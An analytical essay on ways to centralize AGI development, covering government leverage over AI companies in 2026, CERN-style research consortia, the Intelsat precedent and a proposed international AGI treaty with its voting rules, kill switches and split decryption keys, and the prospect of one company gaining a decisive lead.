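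A golden share would provide more control for less money. In principle it could carry a veto over the training or release of a dangerous model, which might be valuable if an independent body held the share. But the U.S. Steel share gives its main powers to the president. A similar share in each AI company would give the president the final decision about every frontier model, while the companies would still look independent.

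The discussion did not lead to public ownership of the industry. The agreement the White House reached with the companies in September instead covered internal controls, audits and board oversight.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary and relies on no statute, so a company can leave without breaking the law. On 3 December the White House announced the first deadlines. Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

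This action has the best chance of any the government took in 2026 of making models safer, because it covers several leading developers at once and concerns what happens inside them. It is also the slowest, with three months between the signing and the first deadline, while Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic expired in three days. The companies must hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may have little to measure the companies against at first.

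The auditors' independence matters more than the dates. Companies that hire their own auditors can choose lenient ones, a familiar problem in financial auditing. An auditor who can test unreleased models and must report serious problems to a regulator would be a real check on the company. If the auditor sees only written policies and reports to the company's board, the audit adds little to what the board could find out itself. Even a strict audit would not provide the speed limit that Gan found missing from the accord.

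The companies could legally refuse to sign, but by September they had good reason to agree. Anthropic had estimated that the Pentagon's sanctions, if courts allowed them, would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Its rivals had also seen a newly released model taken off the market in one evening because of a Commerce Department letter. The companies may have signed anyway, since the commitments were mild and good for public relations, but a company that received a harsher request would remember these events.

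### Several companies under one executive

The events of 2026 confirm the theory's prediction that the government would combine levers and stop short of a takeover, but they fit its account of the causes less well. In the theory's scenarios, the government adds each new lever in response to a foreign threat or a dangerous invention, but the harshest measure of 2026 was a response to a company's refusal to change a contract. Judge Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of the company. The government was also inconsistent: while the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using Mythos.

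Control did not grow steadily either. Lutnick withdrew the June letter in less than three weeks, and Lin blocked most of the measures against Anthropic. This reversibility is an advantage over a government AGI project, because a later president can cancel a licence requirement or an exclusion far more easily than break up a merged laboratory. But a later president could also use the same powers more harshly, citing the D.C. Circuit's ruling as precedent.

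Soft nationalization in 2026 did little to improve safety. The companies kept competing to build more capable models, with no less pressure to cut corners, so it did not provide the time to pause that supporters of centralization hope for. It did add a way to stop a release quickly and the beginnings of outside inspection.

Keeping AI companies private limits government control only partly. Several companies still have the expertise to spot malpractice, and Anthropic's refusal showed that a company will sometimes object publicly even when the consequences for it are severe. The president cannot order their staff to build something, as he could in a project he ran. But the same government can cut off all the companies' contracts and exports, and it can pressure them one at a time. If each company privately decides that resisting would do it too much harm, they will stop checking the government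 even though they remain separate businesses. They could still expose each other's failures, but would have less reason to expose an official's.

Courts were the main limit on the executive, but Lin's first order came about a month after the February announcements and her final ruling after six months. That would be far too slow in an intelligence explosion. Judges also had to apply laws that Congress had written for other problems, such as foreign sabotage of military equipment, which partly explains why two courts reached opposite results on the same facts.

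A law written for frontier AI could preserve the government's power to stop a dangerous model while limiting abuse of that power. Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process based in statute, with clear rules and technical evidence. Such a law could require officials to publish their reasons, apply the same test to every developer and allow an appeal within days. It could give the decision to a regulator whom the president cannot easily dismiss. Several bills before Congress would create a regulator, but none had become law by early December.

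## A research consortium on the model of CERN

A consortium would share the final decisions among several governments, whereas a national AGI project or a government that steers private companies leaves them with one country's executive. The best-known model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and more than a dozen proposals use the name "CERN for AI". Some of them would not centralize AI development.

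### How CERN works

Twelve European countries set up CERN after the Second World War because none of them alone could match American and Soviet physics. They signed its founding treaty in Paris on 1 July 1953. The treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (UK Treaty Series, 1960), restricts CERN to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character". CERN may do no military work, and it must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

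A Council of the member states governs the laboratory. Each state has one vote and sends up to two delegates, in practice one from its government and one from its scientific community. The Council sets the research programme, adopts the budget and appoints a Director to manage the laboratory. Appointing or dismissing the Director requires the votes of two-thirds of all the member states. The Director and staff may not take instructions from any government.

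CERN's members pay in proportion to their national income, and none has to pay more than 25% of the cost of the basic programme. For 2026, the largest shares are Germany's 20.4%, the United Kingdom's 15.1% and France's 13.0%, and the smallest is Estonia's 0.17%. The 25 members together pay 1.23 billion Swiss francs.

Most Council decisions formally need only a simple majority, so the 13 members that pay least could outvote the other 12 while providing an eighth of the money. One safeguard is the Council's custom of seeking a consensus "as close as possible to unanimity" (CERN, *Our Governance*). The other is a double majority in the Finance Committee, which advises the Council. Under the committee's current rules (CERN 2022), a budget recommendation needs most of the states voting and 70% of the contributions of the states present, with abstentions counting as votes against. If every member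 attended, Germany and the United Kingdom could together block a recommendation.

The proposals that borrow CERN's name fall into three groups.

| Proposal | Who else could build frontier AI | Is it centralized development? |
|---|---|---|
| A European laboratory | Everyone who does so now | No, it adds a developer |
| A joint project near AGI | Any company or country that stays out | Only if the leading developers join |
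| A worldwide monopoly | Nobody, legally | Yes |

### A European laboratory

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has published the most detailed plans for a European laboratory. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024) proposes spending €30 billion to €35 billion over three years, roughly eight times as much per year as CERN's members pay. The laboratory would have one main site for researchers and up to five for computers. *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* (Reddel and Pataki) estimates that the laboratory would need about 200,000 Nvidia GB200 "superchips", each containing two AI processors, to compete with the leading companies by 2026.

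*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to govern such a laboratory. Member countries would keep ultimate control through a board of representatives. One independent panel of experts would check that the work matched the laboratory's mission, and another would review decisions to scale up and release models. The founding members would be EU and associated states and trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Later members could join at lower tiers with less access to sensitive technology. Some of the funding would come from companies, licences and renting out computers.

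Hoos and Irgens, who lead a network of European AI laboratories, want a consortium closer to CERN itself. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, they argue that CERN succeeded because a treaty gave it stable funding for decades, it took only public money, and it brought people and equipment together in one place. They also value its independence from the European Commission. Petropoulos and colleagues would instead set up their laboratory under EU law as a Joint Undertaking, a type of partnership body the EU already uses for research.

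Both camps mainly want Europe to stop depending on foreign AI. Their laboratory would compete with the companies at the frontier, so it would not reduce racing. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a new developer affects the risk of disaster only if it enters the top two. The earlier example had capabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, an enmity of 0.5 and a 60% risk of disaster. A European laboratory with a capability of 0.5 would leave that risk unchanged, but one with a capability of 0.7 would halve the leader's lead and raise the risk to 80%.

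A public laboratory could still improve safety in other ways. Reddel and Pataki think it could quickly overtake the companies in safety research, because the companies invest far more in making models capable than in making them safe. If it published its methods, every developer could use them, although none would have to. A cautious public developer might also make private firms more careful, as Dziuda suggested. These gains would depend on the laboratory staying focused on safety, but governments that had paid €30 billion to catch up would press it for competitive products.

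The EU has not funded such a laboratory. In February 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said she had launched the idea of a CERN for AI, and the Commission has since compared two of its programmes to a CERN for AI. Hoos and Irgens reject both comparisons. One programme is largely a bundle of research grants, and the other is a plan for large computing centres called gigafactories.

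The Commission opened bidding for up to seven gigafactories on 30 July 2026. Each would have at least 100,000 advanced AI chips, and together they would more than double the computing power of the EU's existing network of 19 AI data centres (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). The EU and its member states would provide about €10 billion and hope to attract €20 billion from private investors. Only about €1 billion of this was committed when bidding opened, and the chips would still come from American companies (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*). The Commission wants the sites working by mid-2028 (Euronews, 2026, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*).

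Seven sites would hold at least 700,000 chips, more than Reddel and Pataki asked for, but two years later than they wanted. The programme pays for computing power but does not create a shared research staff. Its effect on safety will depend on who rents the chips.

### A joint project near AGI

Demis Hassabis has a different purpose in mind. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said he hoped that, as AGI came close, the world's best researchers would work together in an international equivalent of CERN and take the final steps with scientific care. This would centralize only the most dangerous stage of development. It would also require the leading companies to give up their advantage when it was most valuable. They would first have to agree that AGI was close, and definitions of AGI differ so widely that a company in the lead could honestly disagree.

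Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, would start much earlier. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he proposes a civilian project that pools the resources of many companies and countries and eventually becomes the leading developer. Its members would first build chips and data centres secure enough to resist the most capable states, the level RAND calls SL5. They would then pool their safety research, test each other's models and agree on limits for acceptable risk. Once all this was done, they would combine their computing power and secrets to build systems well beyond human ability, and share weaker versions with the world.

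He suggests two ways to begin without anyone taking a large risk. The members could take turns increasing their contributions, with one company committing 1% of its computing power, another matching it, and the first then going to 3%. They could also sign commitments that take effect only when enough others have signed.

Pooling would let the best security engineers and safety researchers, who now each help a single company, work on the most capable system. If the project got far enough ahead, it could also pause, and a small outsider could not catch up just by ignoring safety. Brundage accepts that the length of any pause would depend on how strong the outsiders were.

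Most of the safety benefits would come late, however. Companies would keep improving their own models during the security and safety stages, and a company that had pledged 3% of its computers could still race with the other 97%. Merging would then speed up progress, because the project would have more computing power and would combine methods that companies had kept from each other. Brundage expects this but thinks that even a fairly reckless version might be safer than letting the companies continue separately. That is plausible if the limits agreed beforehand hold. If they do not, the merged project would move faster and have fewer rivals to expose its mistakes.

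### A worldwide monopoly

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a single secure institution with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. Everyone else would have to keep training runs below a limit, which they suggest setting at 10^24 operations, about a tenth of the computation used for GPT-4. Member states would order cloud companies to refuse larger runs, track advanced chips, and restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Development of specialized systems, such as those that read medical scans, could continue.

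Researchers at MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and redesign them so that people could understand them and predict their limits. They would build something more capable only after proving the current system safe. If they could not prove it safe, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

This would provide more safety than the other proposals, but nearly all of it would come from the ban. *Taking control* (2023), which supports the same consortium, also relies on a worldwide limit on computing power to keep it out of a race. If the ban were enforced, MAGIC could wait as long as it needed. Nobody yet knows how to prove a general AI system safe, so a strict reading of the rule might keep it waiting for years, and the result would be close to a worldwide halt. MAGIC would be a slow and cautious developer with reckless rivals if some states ignored the ban.

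Large training runs need many specialized chips, which makes them fairly easy to find. Hausenloy and colleagues quote a 2023 estimate that fewer than 100 organizations, and perhaps only 30, could gather enough computing power to train the most advanced models. Their plan works best against companies that rent computers from cloud providers in member states. A government that ran its own data centres would be much harder to check. Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether governments would agree to a ban, but they imagine the United States and a few other countries starting with national bans and turning them into a treaty.

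The limit would also have to keep falling as training methods improved. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a model that took 10^24 operations to train in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^22 three years later. After the 100,000-fold gain in Forethought's example of an intelligence explosion, it would take 10^19 operations, which a single modern AI chip could perform in a few hours. No inspector could enforce a limit that low. The ban could survive such a gain only if outsiders never learned the new methods.

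### Publishing results and keeping secrets

CERN can publish its results because doing so does not give anyone else a particle collider. An AI laboratory's weights can be copied, and its training methods would help a rival get more out of fewer chips. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that if MAGIC, their proposed consortium, released methods for making small models as capable as large ones, other developers could apply those methods to the largest models.

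MAGIC would therefore keep its work secret. Its researchers would work in separate compartments, undergo background checks and have their private lives monitored. They could go to prison for leaking, and could not join a similar project after they left. Juijn and colleagues want openness where it is responsible and security where it is necessary, so someone would have to decide case by case. Brundage would keep the weights secret and divide knowledge of the methods among teams, so that one leaker could reveal only part of it. But he would have the project explain publicly how it made decisions and who could change a model's behaviour, because other countries might mistake a secretive project for an attempt to race ahead.

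CERN's treaty also lets each member withhold information that affects its own security. If an AI consortium had the same clause, its members could withhold their companies' best methods.

CERN's ban on military work would be equally hard to copy. An AI consortium could refuse army contracts, but its members would have access to its models, and one that finds software flaws is useful to both hospitals and armies. Brundage calls military use one of the hardest parts of his plan and considers allowing defensive work inside the project.

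### What one vote per state would do

If the United States joined CERN's 25 members in an AI laboratory on CERN's terms, it would have one vote in 26, though it might pay a quarter of the budget and its companies would bring most of the expertise. A double majority like CERN's would make this easier to accept, because the United States could block a budget recommendation with allies that together paid just over 5%. It still could not push through a decision that most members opposed. Washington would probably demand votes weighted by investment, as Intelsat's members had, or stay out.

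Equal votes protect small states and make it difficult for any one government to direct the project. They can also protect a bad Director, because dismissal at CERN takes the votes of 17 of the 25 members. Any nine members could prevent it, including the nine that pay least, which together provide less than 6% of the money. Under MAGIC, many states would take part in the ban but only a few in the most advanced research, so equal votes might matter little if those few controlled the systems.

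Seeking near-unanimity suits a laboratory that plans machines decades ahead. CERN's treaty requires the Council to meet only once a year, but in an intelligence explosion a consortium might have days to respond to a warning. The danger of slow decisions depends on whether the project may continue while members disagree. If it may continue until the Council stops it, a few hesitant governments could delay an urgent pause. If each larger training run needs approval in advance, their hesitation would hold up the project instead. Brundage points out that a member with its own secret AI programme could then vote for delay to catch up, and he suggests leaving some decisions to randomly chosen people with no stake in the outcome.

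CERN's members can leave with as little as three months' notice once the treaty has been in force for seven years. A country that left an AI consortium would take its researchers' knowledge with it. If it had been bound by MAGIC's proposed ban on advanced AI development outside the consortium, its departure could also restart the race to build AGI.

### Whether inspectors would do more

One objection from 2026 is that a CERN for AI distracts governments from a more useful step. The version with political support is a European laboratory that would stay well behind the frontier. A version that improved safety would require a pause and a merger of the leading companies, which their chief executives would resist. On this view, AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research. Governments should therefore first agree on red lines (limits that no developer may cross)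 and then set up a body to verify compliance, like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Hassabis himself has called for an equivalent of the IAEA.

Supporters of a consortium have several replies. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, proposed a CERN for AI and an inspection agency together. The agency would let countries accumulate large amounts of computing power only if they made verifiable safety commitments, and would supervise how the CERN for AI shared its models. Brundage's early work on tamper-proof chips would give inspectors better tools. Juijn and colleagues argue that regulation alone cannot solve the scientific problem of making advanced AI reliable.

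A stronger reply is the Acheson-Lilienthal report's argument for giving the dangerous work to a single authority. If only one laboratory may train large models, inspectors only have to find large training runs elsewhere. If many developers may train them, inspectors have to judge whether each model crosses a red line, and developers can still race up to it.

The objection is convincing against a European laboratory presented as a safety measure, but not against one meant to reduce dependence on American companies. It is less convincing against MAGIC, which would need inspectors anyway to enforce its ban. Governments could create an inspection agency first and add a consortium later, but they could not run a monopoly without some means of inspection. Even someone who wants the monopoly therefore has a good reason to start with the inspectors.

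## A commercial consortium on the model of Intelsat

Intelsat, the satellite consortium, tied votes to investment, which initially gave the United States a majority. CERN, by contrast, gives each member one vote. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue that Intelsat is a useful precedent for AGI because its technology was both commercial and strategically important.

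### How Intelsat began

Two days after the Soviet Union put the first person into space in April 1961, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. They recommended a Moon landing and a global system of communications satellites, a technology in which the United States led. The government also hoped the system would spread American influence in poorer countries.

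AT&T, which carried almost all international calls from the United States, was planning its own satellite network. The design needed expensive ground stations, and AT&T had little commercial reason to serve poorer countries. In 1962 Congress instead created Comsat, a private company. Telecommunications carriers owned half of its shares and the general public owned the rest, and the president appointed three of its 15 directors.

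MacAskill and Hadshar stress that the United States chose to work with other countries before any of them had pressed it to. The allies still had to bargain for influence. Pelton (2025), who worked for both Comsat and Intelsat, recalls in *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry* that Washington first considered separate deals with each country, until the Europeans formed a bloc and insisted on an international organization.

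The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology. The United States brought Canada, Japan and Australia into the talks as a counterweight to Europe. It kept the talks out of the United Nations, where it expected Soviet delays and a demand for one vote per country. The governments signed an interim agreement in August 1964, two years after Congress created Comsat. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969.

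### The interim agreement of 1964

Each member's quota, based on its estimated telephone traffic, set its share of the costs and its votes. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (HMSO, 1966) lists quotas of 61% for the United States, 8.4% for Britain, 6.1% each for France and West Germany, and a combined 18.4% for 15 smaller members. Comsat held the American quota and cast the American votes.

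Ordinary questions needed a simple majority, so Comsat could decide them alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, needed the American votes plus 12.5 points from other members. Britain and France together could supply those points, but no single ally could. For some decisions about the first satellites, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5, so the United States could then make those decisions with their votes even if all the European members objected.

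Countries that joined later could hold at most 17% of the votes in total, and the original members' quotas shrank in proportion. Even at that limit, the United States would have kept a majority, with 61% of the remaining 83%, or 50.6% of all votes.

The United States had influence beyond its votes because an American company, Comsat, managed the system under the committee of members, and Comsat's vice president, John Johnson, chaired the committee. Members usually agreed unanimously, but an early dispute arose when NASA wanted Intelsat to build a slightly improved satellite quickly to support its crewed space flights. The Swiss representative objected that this would delay a much larger satellite that many European countries could use. Johnson persuaded the committee to build NASA's satellite first, though the United States needed some allied votes to do so.

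### A renegotiation that came three years late

The Europeans accepted these terms because they were temporary. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink, so Europe wanted a promise of new talks and the United States wanted to put them off as long as possible. The agreement required the committee to recommend permanent terms by 1 January 1969 and the United States to call a conference within three months of that report. Members were to aim for new terms by 1 January 1970. The conference opened on time, but the new terms took effect only in February 1973. The old terms, and with them the American majority, stayed in force until then.

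The definitive agreements greatly reduced American control. Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), no member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the new board of governors. Substantive decisions needed either two-thirds of the votes, from at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, regardless of their votes. With 40% of the votes, the United States could prevent a two-thirds majority by itself, but it needed at least three other governors on its side to block a decision by the second route. Comsat also had to hand over management to Intelsat's own staff by 1979.

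### Rivals and privatization

The American monopoly on rockets did much to protect Intelsat's monopoly on satellites. A 1965 presidential directive prohibited launching non-Intelsat communications satellites from the United States. France and West Germany then designed their own satellite, Symphonie, partly to catch up with the American aerospace industry, according to the CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program*. They had no rocket to launch it, so they relied on NASA, which launched two Symphonie satellites in 1974 and 1975 on the condition that nobody used them commercially, according to Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie*. Europe had its own rocket, Ariane, by 1979 and its own regional satellite system by 1982. Pelton traces Ariane to the wish to sell launches to Intelsat, so Intelsat's business helped to end the American launch monopoly that had protected it.

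The Soviet Union refused to join Intelsat. Its traffic would have given it 0.5% of the votes, compared with 61% for the United States. It objected to weighted voting, to the goal of a single global system, and to a membership rule that kept out East Germany, North Vietnam, North Korea and China. In 1967 it proposed a rival system, Intersputnik, with one vote for each country. The CIA's *Intersputnik* (1972) doubted that this equality would mean much, because only the Soviet Union could build and launch the satellites.

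In 1972 Intersputnik had nine members, all communist, compared with Intelsat's 83. By then the Soviet Union was willing to use Intelsat satellites for the emergency hotline between Moscow and Washington, although it still refused to join Intelsat. Intersputnik formally gave its members equal votes, but it did not worry Intelsat much, since the Soviet system was years late and at first covered mainly the northern hemisphere.

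The United States stopped supporting Intelsat's monopoly before the Cold War ended. In *Telecommunications*, a statement to Congress for its audit office, GAO, Hecker (2005) dates the change to 1984, when President Reagan decided that competition was in the national interest. A private company, PanAmSat, began launching satellites in 1988, and undersea fibre-optic cables took over much of the telephone traffic. Competitors complained that Intelsat was immune from lawsuits and that its owners were often the same bodies that decided who could enter their national markets. Some Intelsat members thought that governments took too long to make business decisions. By 1996 Comsat's share of Intelsat had fallen to 19%, still the largest, according to GAO.

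Congress passed a law in 2000 that pressed for privatization, and Intelsat transferred its business to a private company in July 2001. A group of investors bought the company in 2005, and SES, a rival based in Luxembourg, bought it in July 2025.

Pelton sees Intelsat's ownership by national telephone monopolies as a basic flaw. Between 1965 and the early 1980s, Intelsat cut its annual charge for a voice circuit from $64,000 to about $10,000, but its owners had little reason to pass the savings on to their customers. An AGI consortium could have a similar problem if it gave its profits and cheapest services to governments and expected them to share the benefits with the public.

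### The proposal for an Intelsat for AGI

In January 2026 MacAskill drafted a treaty based on the Intelsat precedent. He expects many of the specifics to be wrong, and Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of the research behind the draft as work in progress that the group does not plan to continue.

He has also become more hesitant about the whole idea. In a footnote to the newsletter version of the proposal, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he writes that he now thinks it more likely that any intelligence explosion driven by better software will be fairly mild, and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. If he is right about both, a monopoly would add little safety.

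The proposal has nine founding members. Five are the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share secrets. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to the supply of advanced chips. Other countries and large companies could buy shares later. MacAskill does not include Taiwan among the founders, to make it easier for China to join.

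The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Later members could buy 23%. The last 10% would go to all countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build its models, and would own the results.

Members would prohibit training runs above 10^27 operations on their territory unless the project approved them. To get approval, a developer would have to accept inspections showing that its model was not gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. The project could change the limit as methods improved.

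A non-member country that obeyed the limit and did not attack members would be in good standing. It would get part of the profits, access to some models, and a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate its sovereignty. Members would cut any other non-member out of all trade related to AI.

MacAskill wants the project to train models with perhaps three or ten times as much computing power as anyone would otherwise use. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, because the resulting lead would let the project slow down at the critical moment. The length of the lead depends on the speed of progress. If a tenfold increase in computing power is equivalent to a tenfold increase in efficiency, the larger run would give the project a lead of about two years if efficiency tripled every year. The lead would be about ten weeks if efficiency rose 100,000-fold in a year, as in Forethought's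 example of an intelligence explosion.

### Counting the votes

Votes are proportional to shares, so the United States could decide all ordinary matters alone with its 52%. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. These decisions include choosing the company, setting the principles that govern the AI's behaviour, deploying a model and releasing its weights.

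To win a major vote, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points and the support of five other founders. All eight other founders would bring it to 67%, just over the threshold. If the eight held equal parts of their combined 15% and only five agreed, those five would add 9.4 points, and the United States would need another 5.3 from later members.

The other members together could not overrule the United States, because they would have at most 48% of the votes. But any four founders could block a major decision, even with only 7.5% of the shares between them. This protects allies better than the 1964 agreement did. The United States would need about the same fraction of the others' votes as it did then, a little under a third, but under the 1964 agreement Britain and France alone could have supplied those votes.

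These figures assume that every share carries a vote, but companies could buy only non-voting shares, and Forethought does not say clearly whether the 10% reserved for countries in good standing would carry votes. Even India or China would get only about one percentage point from that reserve. Excluding non-voting shares from the total would make the American position much stronger.

| Who votes besides the founders | Votes in total | US share of votes | Points the US still needs for two-thirds |
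|---|---|---|---|
| Countries holding all of the other 33 points | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| Countries that bought the 23 points on sale | 90 | 57.8% | 8.0 |
| Countries in good standing, after companies bought all 23 points | 77 | 67.5% | 0 |
| Nobody | 67 | 77.6% | 0 |

The United States would have two-thirds of the votes by itself once the total fell to 78. That would happen when companies had bought 22 of the 23 points on sale, or 12 if the reserved shares did not count. American technology companies could easily afford to buy that much of a project their government wanted to control.

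The rule that six founders must agree would then be the only limit on the United States, but the draft treaty at the end of the proposal omits it. The draft requires only two-thirds of the votes, even to amend the treaty, so enough sales to companies would let the United States rewrite every safeguard alone. MacAskill probably meant to include the rule in both places, but a negotiator for Britain or Japan would have to insist on it.

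The voting rules also limit how much the other founders could do for safety. A supermajority would have to approve a policy on when to scale up, but each new training run within that policy looks like an ordinary decision that the United States could make alone. Four founders could block a model's deployment, but it is unclear whether deployment includes using the model inside the project to speed up AI research. The definition matters more than a few points of voting share, because internal use could be the most dangerous use of the model during an intelligence explosion.

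Shareholders in this project would also have a financial reason to hurry, because they would earn profits only when it sold something. CERN's members, by contrast, gain nothing by running an experiment sooner. The largest investor would have the most votes on whether to pause, and also the most revenue to lose from a pause.

### Whether the United States would join

MacAskill argues that joining would let the United States share costs, recruit foreign researchers who might refuse to help build an American monopoly, and get first claim on the best chips. He expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. Since nobody would pay for the reserved 10% of shares, the United States would provide about 58% of the money for 52% of the profits, and its partners would cover roughly $420 billion of a $1 trillion run.

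Together, the allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, close their markets to American AI, or start a joint rival, as European countries did with Airbus. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. MacAskill suggests that the allies form a coalition before they approach Washington, as the Europeans did in the 1960s. But their threat to stop the supply of chips would be weaker without the cooperation of Taiwan, which would not be a founder but is home to TSMC, the most important chip manufacturer.

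In some ways the allies have more to bargain with than they had in 1964. American AI companies need them, mainly for chips, whereas the United States needed no foreign technology to build satellites. But it could not use the satellites unless other countries built ground stations or let Americans build them. An American company can train an AI model at home and sell access to it over the internet, and it could stop depending on the allies once it has bought enough chips. The allies would therefore be in the strongest position well before AGI, when governments have the least reason to make such an unusual agreement.

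MacAskill thinks the United States is more likely to join if its leaders expect an intelligence explosion, because other countries would then make more serious threats and leaders would accept higher costs. But expecting an explosion would also make going alone more attractive, since the winner might gain a decisive strategic advantage. Leaders who did not expect an explosion would find cost-sharing attractive but would have little reason to stop their own companies from competing. MacAskill considers it more likely that leaders will not expect one.

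The companies would also resist. In the 1960s Comsat could hire the aircraft maker Hughes to build satellites because Hughes had no satellite service of its own to protect. Frontier AI developers already have customers and investors. One or a few would win the project's contract, and the others would need the project's approval to continue training frontier models. Non-voting shares might compensate some of them, but selling those shares would also increase American control of the project.

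### Whether the safeguards would survive a takeover

The voting rules would not stop the American president from seizing the AGI once the project had built it, so the design relies on two technical safeguards.

The first is a kill switch in every data centre, available to the leaders of all the founding members. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. If any one leader could use the switches, each founder could force a pause even without winning a vote. This might be the strongest safety feature in the proposal. But one government could also threaten a shutdown to extract concessions, and a hacker who stole the codes could shut the project down.

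American soldiers could try to disconnect the switches in American data centres before anyone used them. MacAskill doubts in a footnote that the United States would accept the switches. A milder version, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden, would let each founder own some of the chips and destroy only its own. The allies could then deprive the United States of half of the project's computing power. At the pace of the intelligence explosion that Forethought describes, better methods would make up for that loss in about three weeks.

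The second safeguard is to encrypt the model's weights and split the decryption key among the founders, so that at least six must cooperate to unlock them. MacAskill suggests using Shamir's secret sharing. In its simplest form, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each participant receives one point on the line. One point reveals nothing about the key, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height, but any two points determine the line. To require six participants, the method uses a curve that takes six points to determine. The United States would therefore need the shares of five other governments to unlock a stored model.

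Encryption protects stored weights much better than weights in use. A model must be decrypted inside the chips that run it, so a project that served customers continuously would always have working copies in its American data centres. Engineers with physical access could try to copy them. Chips designed to resist tampering would make this harder, but the United States would have time and the world's best specialists. It could also train a replacement, since it would have half the computers and probably most of the contractor's staff.

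Both safeguards would still make a takeover slower and more visible. An American official could not quietly change the project's aims, and the allies would know at once that a takeover had begun. They could then cut off the project's chips, which would matter if it was still far from AGI but might matter little if it had already succeeded. One of the unsolved questions MacAskill and Hadshar list is whether anyone could enforce the members' commitments after one member had gained a decisive strategic advantage.

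The same doubt applies to the promise of permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, since the United States gave up its Intelsat majority only after its technical lead had begun to shrink. The draft also doesn't say what happens if members miss the deadline. A default written into the treaty, such as an automatic cut in the American vote to 40%, could at least remove the incentive to delay.

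### Security among nine governments

Sharing a project with eight other countries would give spies more people, buildings and ministries to target. If each of nine governments had an independent 5% chance of leaking an important training method in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 37%. Five of the proposed founders belong to a long-standing intelligence-sharing alliance, but the other four do not. Even a close ally can be a source of leaks. Klaus Fuchs, who joined the Manhattan Project as part of the British mission, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union.

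Intelsat had little need to worry about spreading technical knowledge among its members. They could use inventions made under its contracts without paying royalties, except those concerning rockets. When competing bids were equally good, Intelsat also tried to distribute contracts among members in proportion to their quotas. An AGI project that did the same would teach nine countries how to build frontier models. This would make it harder for any one government to dominate the others, but also harder to maintain the monopoly and any pause that depended on it.

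Dividing the decryption key would make the stored weights safer than in one country, because a thief would need shares from six governments. Training methods cannot be protected this way, since researchers have to understand them to use them. Members might also steal less, because they would have less reason to spy on a project they partly owned or to build a rival. MacAskill and Hadshar also suggest giving full technical access only to a small group of founders. Limiting that group to the Five Eyes countries would reduce the number of places where leaks could occur, but the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would have to supply the chip industry's essential equipment and parts to a project whose methods they could not see.

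## One company with a decisive lead

One company could also gain a monopoly on AGI without a treaty, a new law or any government plan, if it got so far ahead that nobody could catch up. This could result from ordinary competition once the leading company's AI took over its research.

### How a company could pull away

Suppose two companies improve their models at the same speed and one is three months ahead. The leader is the first to build AI that can do its researchers' jobs, which makes its progress ten times as fast. When the follower reaches that point three months later, the leader has made progress that would have taken 30 months at the old speed. The follower then speeds up too and, if it has similar computers, stays three months behind, so the gap in progress remains that large.

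A three-month lead over a rival lasts only while progress is fast. If both companies run into the same limit, such as a shortage of chips, the follower reaches it three months after the leader and the gap closes. To keep its advantage, the leader would have to use those months to hold the follower back, for instance by buying up chips, sabotaging the follower's systems or persuading the government to ban it.

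A leading company would benefit from keeping its best models internal. Rivals could not train on the models' outputs or use the models for research, and the company could run experiments on chips that would otherwise serve customers. It would lose some revenue, but it could still sell a weaker model that was better than any rival's. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain withholds a model from the public because the model is dangerous and because the company wants to focus on automating its own research.

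Companies already hold models back. Like Anthropic with Mythos 5, OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Both companies gave safety as the reason. Outsiders would find it hard to tell such caution from a wish to keep an advantage.

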